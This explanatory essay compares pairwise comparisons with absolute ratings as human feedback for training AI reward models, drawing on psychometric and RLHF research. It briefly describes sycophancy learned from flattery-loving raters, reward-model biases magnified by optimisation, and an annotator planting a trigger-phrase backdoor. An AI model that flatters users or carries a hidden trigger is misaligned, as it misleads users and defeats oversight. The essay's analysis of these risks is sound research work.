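# Pairwise comparisons or absolute ratings: which feedback format better resists strategic and biased human raters

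## Two ways to ask for a judgment, and how the answers train a model

Developers train AI assistants partly by asking people to judge a model's responses and then adjusting the model to write more of what those people liked. These judgments come in two main formats. In an absolute rating, a person scores one response on its own, for example from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one.

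Psychologists have debated much the same choice between comparisons and ratings for decades, because job applicants filling in personality questionnaires and managers appraising their staff, like people who rate AI responses, do not always answer honestly or carefully. The format matters because some distortions cancel out when a rater compares two things, while others remain or grow.

### One pair of answers, judged twice

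For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same responses. One prompt asked for Manchester United's all-time leading goal scorer. The small language model Alpaca-7B named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, in one answer and "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414, in the other. Three people scored the Rooney answer on its own and all gave it 7, while three others scored the Chapman answer and all gave it 1. Another three compared the answers side by side and all chose Rooney. Both formats favored the same answer, but only the ratings recorded the size of the gap.

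Another prompt included an encyclopaedia-style passage and asked what Age of Empires, a series of video games, is. One response summarised the passage, and the other copied it almost word for word. Both broke off mid-sentence. All three people who compared the responses chose the copy because it had more detail. But the people who scored each response separately gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy an average of 4. One of them gave the copy a 2 because it "simply copies the input".

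Over 500 pairs, the order implied by the scores differed from the direct choice about 60% of the time. In most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and only about 14% of all pairs were outright reversals. Some of the conflict is also ordinary disagreement between people, because different annotators worked in each format. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's choices against the verdict of three others, agreement was 62.7%, even with half credit where only one side called a tie.

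The two formats agree much more closely when the same annotators do both jobs in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses at once, had them score each from 1 to 5, and then asked which was better and by how much. The stated preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But where two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A comparison picks up differences too small for a five-point scale, though we can't tell from this percentage whether they are differences in quality or only in polish.

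### From answers to a trained model

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the AI system against the reward model. A reward model is a second model that scores responses in place of the human raters, who could not read everything the system produces in training.

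OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

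RLHF is now one of several stages in a model's later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as mostly shaping style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer method rewards models for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Human judgment therefore matters most where no automatic check can correct it.

The first step is to turn answers into labels. A rating is stored as a prompt, a response and a number, and a comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual training method learns nothing from ties in comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues dropped them. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no "equally good" option, so that they had to choose, but still had to discard the 22% of samples in which disagreement between annotators left an overall preference of zero.

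Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take a language model and fit it with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for each response. To train it on choices they need a rule that connects two such numbers with the probability of a choice, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A), gives the form in general use:

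P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, a lead of two 88%, and a lead of three 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising this quantity over all the recorded pairs:

Loss = -log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the rater preferred the Rooney answer, and the reward model already scores it two points above the Chapman answer. The loss on that pair is about 0.13, and training barely changes the model. If the model instead scores the Rooney answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13 and training makes a large correction.

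The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Training on ratings is simpler. The reward model predicts the score s that the rater gave, and the loss is the squared error:

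Loss = (r - s)²

If one rater gives a response 5 and another gives it 7, the prediction with the smallest total error is 6, their average. Anything that shifts the ratings therefore shifts the prediction the model is trained to make. For example, a rater who adds a point to every rating changes what the reward model learns, unless someone corrects for it.

Ratings and comparisons produced similarly accurate reward models when Wang and colleagues trained on both, using the same prompts and responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, while Bradley-Terry training on comparisons reached between 91.5% and 92.7%, depending on how it used the strength of each preference. The best model, at 94.1%, was trained first with regression and then on comparisons. The data came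 from paid annotators, and the team had filtered it for disagreement. Because the formats perform about equally with raters like these, the case for either one has to rest largely on how it performs with less reliable raters. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

In the last step, optimisation, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change the model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Bansal and colleagues mainly used a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the model writes n responses (here 64) and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They trained their reward models on judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human data on that scale cost too much, but people judged the results. In direct comparisons with an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's responses won 33.9% of the time without selection,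 39.2% when the ratings-based reward model picked them, and 45.1% when the comparison-based one did.

The comparison-based selection lost its lead when people scored the responses separately. It gained 4.3 points over unaided Alpaca, while the ratings-based selection gained 5. Each format did better than the other when the evaluation also used it, so a team that trains and evaluates with the same format will tend to overestimate that format.

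Optimisation also magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose raters give long answers a slight, undeserved bonus. The reward model learns the bonus, and a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring of 64 responses will then favour length on every prompt, far more consistently than any rater did.

### Biased, careless and strategic raters

A biased rater means to answer truthfully but errs in a consistent direction. The commonest forms have names:

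- Leniency is a tendency to score everything too high, as when a manager gives a 6 to work that colleagues would give a 5. Leniency drift is its growth over time: the same manager gives that work a 5 in January and a 6 in June.
- A response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the content. Some people only ever tick 1 or 7.
- Halo is an overall impression that pulls separate ratings together. A rater who enjoys the tone of a response marks its facts as more accurate too.
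- A distractor is a feature that has nothing to do with the stated criterion but sways the judge anyway.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise test for the distractor. The test is to rewrite a response, for instance to sound more assertive, while keeping its quality on the stated criterion the same. If the judgment changes, the evaluator has been distracted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two everyday cases: a labeler who prefers a longer response because it appears more helpful, and one who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Flattery works the same way, since a rater with a mistaken belief about history may prefer the response that agrees with it. A model that learns from such choices drifts into sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

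A careless rater isn't trying to push the model in any particular direction. They might click the left-hand response forty times in a row without reading any of the responses. Casper and colleagues note that annotators often earn a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some workers now pass their tasks to a chatbot.

In strategic misreporting, a rater knowingly reports something other than what he thinks. The classic case is faking, the deliberate distortion of one's answers to gain an advantage, as when an applicant who is always late strongly agrees that she is punctual. In AI feedback, the usual aim is to change the model's behaviour. A rater who wants an assistant to favour one political party might give 1 to a balanced response that he thinks deserves a 5. Casper and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an annotator plants a hidden fault in the model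 by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. They were unsure how feasible such attacks would be.

These differences matter because each kind of error needs a different remedy. Independent careless errors tend to average out as more people judge the same response, but a bias that everyone shares does not. Strategic raters adapt to the rules, so a new format may only change how they lie. The raw data don't show which kind of rater produced them, since a column of 7s can come from a generous rater, a bored one or a strategic one.

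### What questionnaires can and cannot teach

Much of the evidence on format and dishonesty comes from personality testing. The ordinary questionnaire item is what researchers call single-stimulus. It presents one statement, such as "I finish things on time", and the respondent marks a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A forced-choice questionnaire puts two or more statements into a block and has the respondent choose or rank them by how well they fit:

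- I finish things on time.
- I consider what motivates people.

*From Likert to Forced Choice* (Fu, Kyllonen and Tan, 2024) cites both statements as highly desirable ones that shared a larger block in an occupational test. Since both sound good, an applicant cannot simply claim every desirable trait. Forced choice does reduce faking, but it also changes the measurement. Fu and colleagues gave rating questionnaires to about 1,000 people and forced-choice forms to about 2,400 others, with statements from a common pool. They could not assume that a statement would behave the same way in both formats. This resembles the disagreement between scores and choices over Alpaca's answers.

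This questionnaire format is related to comparing AI responses, but differs in two ways. The block above compares two traits of one person, punctuality and insight into people, while a rater compares two AI responses on a single criterion, overall quality. The questionnaire respondent is also very often the person being measured, with a job at stake, whereas the rater is judging something else and may not care which response wins. Fu and colleagues also note that choosing the statement that describes you best differs from expressing a preference among options.

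Test designers limit faking by making it hard to see which answer looks best, whereas raters giving AI feedback are asked to say which answer looks best. A finding that forced choice reduces faking by applicants therefore does not show that pairwise comparison restrains annotators who like flattery or want to steer the model.

The closer parallel is a manager who compares employees with one another, or an examiner who compares essays. Both judge separate objects on a common criterion, and neither is being assessed, though a manager may well have favourites. Research on written text already uses this kind of comparison. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) takes 1,271 arguments from 20 debate topics and turns 13,952 pairwise comparisons into quality scores with the same Bradley-Terry model that is used to train reward models. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social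 Science with LLMs* (2025) cites 2017 work by Carlson and Montgomery in which pairwise comparisons measured qualities of text more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. It also notes that studies using one format often lack an adequate comparison with the other, so head-to-head evidence is limited even for written text.

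## What a comparison cancels and what it leaves in

A strict examiner and a lenient one can disagree about the marks for two essays and still agree on which essay is better. Biases other than leniency can change the choice as well as the marks, and a little algebra shows which ones.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The algebra goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who looks at the same handwriting specimen several times sees a little more excellence in it on some occasions than on others. He took the most common impression as the specimen's value. When the person compares specimens A and B, the one that makes the higher impression at that moment wins. The person may not answer "equal".

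Over many repetitions, the share of wins for A shows how far apart the two values lie:

S_A - S_B = x * √(σ_A² + σ_B² - 2 * r * σ_A * σ_B)

The left side is the gap between the two values. σ_A and σ_B measure how much the impressions of each specimen vary, and r is the correlation between those variations, so the square root gives the spread of the difference. x is the share of wins converted to standard deviations, so a share of 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1.

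Shared bias enters through the correlation r. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, which makes r high. Suppose the gap is 0.4 in A's favor and each spread is 1. If the two impressions vary independently, A wins 61% of the time. If r is 0.75, A wins 71%, because most of the variation moves both specimens together and drops out of the difference. If the judge rated the specimens on different days, all of that variation would remain in the difference between the ratings.

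Putting two things side by side can also distort how they are judged. An unusually good specimen may make the one beside it look worse, though Thurstone thought this effect was slight for material as complex as handwriting.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats on a variety of tasks with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Comparisons were less noisy per answer and typically took less time, but each one usually gave less information than a score. Which format produced the better estimate depended on how much less noisy the comparisons were.

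### Why leniency drops out

Brown, Inceoglu and Lin, in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*, applied Thurstone's law to staff appraisals in which bosses, peers and subordinates all assess the same manager. They write t for the value a rater truly sees in an item and t' for the value the rater expresses:

t' = c * t + d

Here d is a constant that the rater adds to everything, such as leniency, and c stretches or shrinks the rater's values. If the same c and d apply to both items, the difference is:

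t'_A - t'_B = (c * t_A + d) - (c * t_B + d) = c * (t_A - t_B)

The comparison cancels the leniency d but leaves the stretch c. As long as c is positive, it can't change the sign of the difference, so the rater still prefers the same item.

Take a user who asks an AI assistant whether a business plan is sound. Response A points out that the plan leaves out rent. Response B is slightly less useful and opens by admiring the user's instinct for business. On a scale from 1 to 7, suppose their true values are 5.0 and 4.6. A rater with a leniency of 1.5 sees them as 6.5 and 6.1. The gap is 0.4 either way, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A the same chance of winning:

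P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-0.4)) ≈ 0.60

Absolute ratings go wrong when different people score the two responses. If an accurate rater gives A its 5.0 and the lenient rater gives B a 6.1, B appears to be better by 1.1 points. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes the same problem at academic conferences, where different reviewers may score different papers, each on a private scale. It discusses the common remedy of using only the order of each reviewer's scores. That order stays correct if a reviewer shifts or stretches the scale, or even bunches the middle and spreads out the top, as long as the reviewer always gives a better paper a higher score.

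Subtracting one rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A also removes d. A comparison has this subtraction built in, but a reward model that learns to predict raw ratings does not perform it.

The constants c and d only have to stay the same during a single comparison. Brown and colleagues point out that they may differ between blocks of a questionnaire, provided they are the same within each block. If a manager grows more lenient between January and June, the change doesn't affect a comparison made in either month. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists freedom from biases that change over time as an advantage of comparisons.

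Economists' models of choice follow the same rule. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistical software, gives the example of a commuter choosing between a car and a bus. The commuter's age is the same whichever they take, so it can affect the choice only if it changes the value of one option relative to the other. Likewise, a rater's generosity affects a comparison only if the rater is more generous to one response than to the other.

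The requirement that c be positive is easy to meet. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored AI responses from 0 to 100 for PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. For each person, he estimated how steeply their scores rose with the predictions of a shared reward model. After he pulled the noisy individual estimates towards the average, only one person had a negative slope, and it was close to zero.

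### The stretch changes how decisive the choices look

The stretch c doesn't change which response a rater prefers, but in the Bradley-Terry model it changes how often the rater picks that response. If the true gap between A and B is 0.4, a rater with c = 2 has a gap of 0.8 and picks A 69% of the time, while a rater with c = 0.5 has a gap of 0.2 and picks A 55% of the time. If a developer pools equal numbers of choices from these two raters, A wins 62% of them, and fitting a reward model to the pool gives a gap of 0.49, which matches neither rater's gap nor the true one.

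Pairwise comparisons remove one kind of "stretch" and leave another. Some raters see the same gap as everyone else but record it in more extreme numbers. This difference disappears when raters only choose between A and B, because they have no numbers to exaggerate. Other raters perceive a gap that is large relative to the fluctuation in their own impressions, so they choose more consistently. This kind of stretch remains because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of fluctuation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a broader model with the noise scale set to 1. Doubling the values makes choices more consistent unless the noise doubles too, in which case the choices don't change.

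We can't tell from the choices whether a rater sees larger gaps or has steadier impressions. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that for this family of models the two are the same equation written in different ways. The rater who picks A 69% of the time may perceive twice the gap, or the ordinary gap with half the noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses this fact to describe effort, multiplying the gap by a number that is 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for one who answers at random. A careless annotator's choices therefore look like those of someone who sees hardly any difference between the responses.

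This matters when different people judge different material. If steady raters handle medical questions and erratic ones handle poetry, the reward model might learn a true gap of 0.4 as 0.8 for medicine and 0.2 for poetry. These gaps would be the wrong size even if every preference favored the better response.

With ratings, a developer who knows which person gave which score can estimate c and d for each person and correct for both. Raj did this for the PRISM raters. The personal corrections cut the typical error in predicting a score to 23.3 points, from 25.5 with one conversion for everybody. The share of pairs that the reward model put in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because a shift and a positive stretch cannot change the order. The Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on the size of the gaps, fell by 5.7% on average, and most of the improvement came from a minority of raters.

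### A bias that favours one response stays

Leniency cancels because it adds the same amount to both items. Brown and colleagues also consider a bias f that acts on items with different strengths. Writing k_A and k_B for those strengths:

t'_A = t_A + k_A * f

t'_B = t_B + k_B * f

t'_A - t'_B = (t_A - t_B) + (k_A - k_B) * f

If the strengths are equal, the last term is zero and the bias disappears, which is why designers of personality tests try to pair statements that look equally good. Otherwise, part of the bias remains, and more comparisons won't remove it. In the real appraisals that Brown and colleagues examined, the main distortion was uneven in this way.

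In the example, let f be the rater's weakness for flattery and set it to 1. Response A contains a trace of flattery, with strength 0.1, while B's admiring opening has strength 0.8. The rater now sees A as 5.1 and B as 5.4:

Gap = 0.4 + (0.1 - 0.8) * 1 = -0.3

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(0.3)) ≈ 0.43

The worse response now scores higher. Adding the leniency of 1.5 again gives 6.6 and 6.9, and the gap is still -0.3. So the comparison removes the 1.5-point leniency bias, which doesn't affect the order, but keeps the 0.7-point difference that reverses it. B moves ahead at any f above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so the reversal can happen without the full weakness for flattery.

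How far a bias shifts a group's combined choices depends on whether its members share it. Thurstone warned that his method was less safe for a group split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Suppose half the raters enjoy flattery (f = 1) and half dislike it equally (f = -1). The first half choose A 43% of the time and the second half 75%. Together they choose A 59% of the time, which is close to the unbiased 60% only because the group is evenly split. If most raters liked flattery, too few would dislike it to offset the bias.

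Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that a simple reward model trained on comparisons learns only from differences between the two responses' features, so a feature that both responses have to the same degree contributes nothing. If flattery tends to appear in the winning response, the model gives it a positive weight, which optimisation can then magnify.

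Ratings give the same result in this algebra. If the same rater scored the responses separately on a fine enough scale, the scores would be 5.1 and 5.4, and the gap would again be -0.3. The formats can differ only if the format itself changes f or the strengths, for instance because seeing two responses side by side makes the warmer tone of one more noticeable. Only experiments can show whether that happens, and the model judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested were more easily swayed when they compared responses than when they rated them separately.

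### Whole-number scores hide the bias and the true difference

Most rating scales accept only whole numbers. Without the flattery, 5.0 and 4.6 both round to 5, and with it, 5.1 and 5.4 do too, so the recorded scores are tied in both cases. Rounding hides both the flattery's effect on the rater and the fact that A was better.

Rounding also keeps a rater's leniency from cancelling exactly when we subtract one of their scores from another. A leniency of 1.8 raises true values of 5.0 and 4.6 to 6.8 and 6.4, which round to 7 and 6, a full point apart. A leniency of 2.5 pushes both values past the top of the scale, so both responses get a 7.

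A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of pairs tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, the scores tied on 3,662 pairs where a reference score favoured one response. When asked to compare those responses directly, the same model nearly always picked a winner and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so a comparison could recover information missing from the scores.

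Absolute ratings can also hide bias that comparisons reveal. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI models that judge recorded speech. When two recordings differed only in added silence, one judge gave both the same score in about 85% of pairs, but in direct comparisons it chose the padded version only 7% of the time. Another judge gave louder recordings no higher scores on average but preferred them in 59% of comparisons.

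How much a comparison reveals depends on which answers it allows. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) presents a general model that treats the answer as a difference cut into categories by thresholds. A single threshold at zero gives a plain choice between A and B. If raters may also answer "about the same" and do so for any gap under half a point, differences of 0.4 and -0.3 both fall into that middle category, and the comparison hides as much as the ratings did. More categories preserve more information about the size of a gap. Lambert describes comparison forms with eight degrees of preference and no middle option, but notes that developers still reduced those answers to a winner and a loser for training.

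When a comparison doesn't allow ties, a judge with no real preference must still pick a winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), model judges often changed their verdicts when they repeatedly compared responses they had scored almost equally. A single verdict on such a pair is therefore poor evidence that one response is better or that the judge is biased.

### Averaging brings the bias back

The tie at 5 disappears when there are many scores. Suppose that 100 raters score each response, and that each rater's impression is off by a random amount, from half a point too low to half a point too high. For A, whose value with flattery is 5.1, about 10 raters have an impression above 5.5 and write 6, and the other 90 write 5, so the average is 5.1. For B, at 5.4, about 40 write 6 and 60 write 5, so the average is 5.4. The averages show the full gap of -0.3, even though every rater wrote a whole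 number.

The true difference reappears in the same way. Without flattery, all 100 raters give A a 5, while about 40 give B a 4 and 60 give it a 5, so A averages 5.0 and B about 4.6.

The random error makes this possible, because if every rater had exactly the same impression, they would all round it the same way and the tie would be permanent. With ten scores per response, the gap of -0.3 is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance, but with a hundred it is more than five.

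Training on ratings has much the same effect as scoring one response a hundred times. The reward model is trained to predict the average score, and it can pool thousands of different responses that flatter the user. If those responses receive a 6 slightly more often than their quality deserves, the model can learn to overrate flattery slightly. A coarse scale may therefore keep flattery from deciding which of two responses scores higher, but it does little to protect a model trained on a large set of ratings.

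The table shows what happens to each distortion when the same rater judges both responses.

| Distortion | Absolute rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, equal for both responses | Kept in each score; subtraction cancels it, apart from rounding | Cancelled |
| Leniency drift between sessions | Kept | Cancelled, if leniency is steady within each pair |
| Habit of using extreme or middle scores | Kept | Not expressible in a plain choice |
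| Larger perceived gaps relative to noise | Kept as wider gaps between scores | Kept as more decisive choices; the favourite stays the same |
| Flattery of equal strength in both responses | Kept in each score | Cancelled |
| Flattery stronger in one response | Kept, though rounding may hide it until scores are averaged | Kept, and can reverse the choice |
| Bias smaller than one step of the scale | Often not expressible in a single score; returns in the average | Kept as a shift in how often each response wins |

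## Leniency, drift and halo when people rate others

Suppose two people score AI responses from 1 to 7. The lenient rater adds 2 points to each response's true score, and the severe rater subtracts 1. If the lenient rater scores a response worth 4 and the severe rater scores one worth 5, the worse response gets a 6 and the better one gets a 4. A developer who pools these scores teaches the reward model that the worse response is 2 points better.

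If the raters swap responses, the better response gets a 7 and the worse one a 3, so a true gap of 1 becomes a gap of 4. When the developer assigns responses at random, both cases are equally likely and the average gap is (-2 + 4)/2 = 1, which is correct. Random assignment therefore turns leniency into noise that averages out over more scores. But if the lenient rater scores poetry and the severe one scores medicine, every poem gets 3 points more than a medical answer of the same value, however many responses they score.

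Drift distorts ratings in a similar way. Suppose a team scores its old model in January and its new one in June, and its raters become half a point more lenient in between. The new model will average half a point higher than the old one even if it is no better.

None of this affects a comparison in which one rater sees both responses, because the rater's leniency cancels out. The value of this advantage depends on how large these distortions are in practice and whether correcting the ratings would be easier than switching to comparisons.

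### Scores rise when someone has to face the result

In *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating*, written for the US Air Force, Highland and Berkshire (1951) reported that the Army's old efficiency rating had put over 98% of officers in the top categories and little more than 1% in the middle one. Richardson, a specialist they cite, thought over-rating grew with every year a scale stayed in use.

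In an experiment by Stockford and Bissell, supervisors' ratings of workers averaged 60 out of 100 when they went straight to the company's personnel department. Two weeks later, when supervisors had to discuss their ratings with the workers, the average was 84. It is very unlikely that the workers had improved that much in two weeks.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in online marketplaces. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, but an earlier paper on one marketplace, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), estimated that at least 35-45% of the rise was due to lower standards.

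Their explanation is that giving bad feedback causes trouble for the rater, and that what counts as bad depends on how future customers read the score. In a marketplace where most sellers average 4 stars, a 4 does no harm. But if some buyers give 5 to avoid an argument, the average rises and a 4 begins to look like a complaint. Then even a buyer who thinks the work deserved a 4 has a reason to give 5, which pushes the average up again. When the marketplace they studied introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid as long as their answers stayed private, and scores began to inflate once the answers became public.

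An annotator who scores AI responses doesn't have to meet the author afterwards, so this pressure should be weaker. Scores might still drift for other reasons. For example, someone who has read a thousand fluent answers may expect more of the next one, which would lower scores over time.

### The first forced-choice appraisals

During the Second World War, US Army personnel researchers developed a forced-choice form for rating officers. The statements in a block could look equally complimentary, but only some had distinguished effective officers from ineffective ones in earlier trials, so a rater who wanted to help a friend couldn't easily tell which choice would raise the score.

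Sisson's 1948 comparison of the old and new forms used official ratings that counted towards officers' careers. Highland and Berkshire report that the forced-choice scores were only somewhat less skewed towards the top, mainly because more officers received low scores. They warned that most other evidence on leniency came from experimental ratings, where raters had less reason to be generous. The reported validities were also weaker than they looked, because researchers usually checked the forms against other judgments by the same supervisors rather than against work done.

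Highland and Berkshire then tried six forced-choice designs on instructors at Air Force technical schools and compared the scores with separate rankings of the instructors. Blocks of four favourable statements generally worked best. Two designs that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements had the lowest correlations with the rankings, 0.53 and 0.56, but the highest internal consistency, 0.96 and 0.97. This would make sense if mixed blocks let raters express the same general opinion repeatedly, making their answers highly consistent without providing much information about the instructor.

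### What 4,675 appraisals show about halo

Halo seems to be a more serious problem in appraisals than leniency. Brown and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Barr and Raju that found a real but small leniency effect in feedback from several raters. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives an early example of halo, using the psychologist Edward Thorndike's figures for 137 aviation cadets. One judge's ratings of the cadets' intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of their leadership, 0.64 with their character and 0.51 with their physique. Intelligence and leadership may well go together, but it is harder to believe that intelligence and physique are so closely related.

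Brown and colleagues had far more data, from appraisals that 21 British organisations carried out between 2004 and 2011. The 4,675 assessments covered 922 managers and came from 795 bosses, 1,149 peers, 1,857 subordinates and 874 of the managers themselves. Each assessor worked through 40 blocks of four statements. A block might contain "is entrepreneurial", "draws accurate conclusions", "leads the team" and "produces imaginative solutions". The assessor rated how often the manager did each of these, from "hardly ever" to "nearly always", then marked which of the four were most and least typical of the manager.

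The statements covered 16 competencies, such as planning, leadership and written communication. Brown and colleagues scored them in three ways:

- They took the ratings at face value.
- They corrected the ratings by adding a common factor to the statistical model, to absorb whatever pushed all of a person's ratings up or down together.
- They ignored the ratings and used only the choices, which they analysed with a model based on Thurstone's law.

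The common factor accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the competencies the form was supposed to measure. In subordinates' ratings, it accounted for 36% of the variation in an average statement, against 24% for the intended competency. The corresponding figures were 32% and 29% for peers, 29% and 35% for bosses, and 25% and 30% for managers rating themselves.

The table gives the main results for the three methods. All the figures are correlations.

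| Result | Raw ratings | Corrected ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair of competencies, rated by subordinates | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Two raters of the same manager, average competency | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Two raters in the same role, such as two peers | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Two raters in the same role, overall appraisal score | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Others' appraisals and matching traits in a personality test | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

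The raw ratings on 160 statements measured little more than one overall impression. Specialist knowledge and resilience, for instance, correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 before correction and at zero after it. The correction left some correlations in place. Commercial awareness and strategic orientation, which plausibly go together, still correlated at 0.6 to 0.7.

Forced choice did slightly better than corrected ratings on most measures of agreement, and both beat raw ratings by a much larger margin. On the overall appraisal score, however, forced choice helped but correction barely did. According to Brown and colleagues, an organisation can fit the forced-choice model once and reuse it, but must refit the correction whenever the setting changes, because the common factor may behave differently in the new setting.

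In bosses' ratings, the common factor affected "is effective in leading others" almost five times as strongly as "pays attention to the political process". Plain leniency and halo as textbooks describe it should both lift all statements about equally, so the factor was neither. Raters seem to have raised the scores for whatever a good manager is supposed to do. They may have wanted to help the manager, or filled gaps in their memory with a general idea of leadership, but Brown and colleagues could not tell which.

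I would not treat the whole factor as error, either.

Two raters of the same manager agreed somewhat on the size of this boost (a correlation of 0.24). This could be because some managers really were better all round, or because the raters shared a mistake. The model lets competencies correlate, so it can keep some genuine all-round ability, but some of what it removes may not be bias.

The design is also a limited test of formats, because the same people rated and ranked the same statements on the same page, and one task could have influenced the other.

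For AI feedback, it matters that the forced choice set two qualities of one person against each other, as personality questionnaires do. Write h_A for the halo that lifts everything about response A, and suppose a rater has to say whether A is stronger on accuracy or on tone:

(accuracy_A + h_A) - (tone_A + h_A) = accuracy_A - tone_A

The halo cancels. But pairwise feedback normally sets the same quality of two responses against each other:

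(accuracy_A + h_A) - (accuracy_B + h_B) = (accuracy_A - accuracy_B) + (h_A - h_B)

Halo remains when a rater compares two AI responses. Suppose response A deserves a 4 for accuracy and response B a 4.5, but A's charm adds a halo of 1. The rater then sees A as a 5 and B as a 4.5, and wrongly picks A as the more accurate response. So although forced choice reduces halo in appraisals, that success doesn't carry over to ordinary comparisons of AI responses.

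### Comparing employees with one another

Research in which raters judge employees against each other is a closer match. Goffin and Olson (2011), in *Is It All Relative?*, reviewed studies of job performance, attitudes and personality that had tried both comparative and absolute ratings. They found that comparative ratings were generally more valid, even though researchers in these fields used absolute ratings almost exclusively.

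One possible reason is that comparison makes people think more. In *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019) asked people how they arrived at ratings of their own work. They reported making a single judgment for an absolute rating, but for a relative one they first judged their performance and then compared it with a reference group. Because the study covered self-ratings, and people's accounts of their own thinking are not always reliable, it is only weak evidence about how managers judge staff.

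Comparative ratings in this research also usually differ from pairwise choices, because the rater places a person relative to a group rather than just picking the better of two people. Their advantage might come from ranking people more accurately, or from a shared reference point that keeps raters from each using a private scale.

### Order and placement

A recent study of AI reviewers separates those two explanations. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) chose 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, to cover the whole range of human reviewers' scores. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, read the abstracts. In one condition it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another it picked the better of two papers, and Huang and Zhou turned the results into ratings with the Elo system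 from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

Both methods ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.42 for direct scoring and 0.41 for comparison. But direct scores were 2.1 points too high on average, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had put below that mark, while comparison rejected 66.4%.

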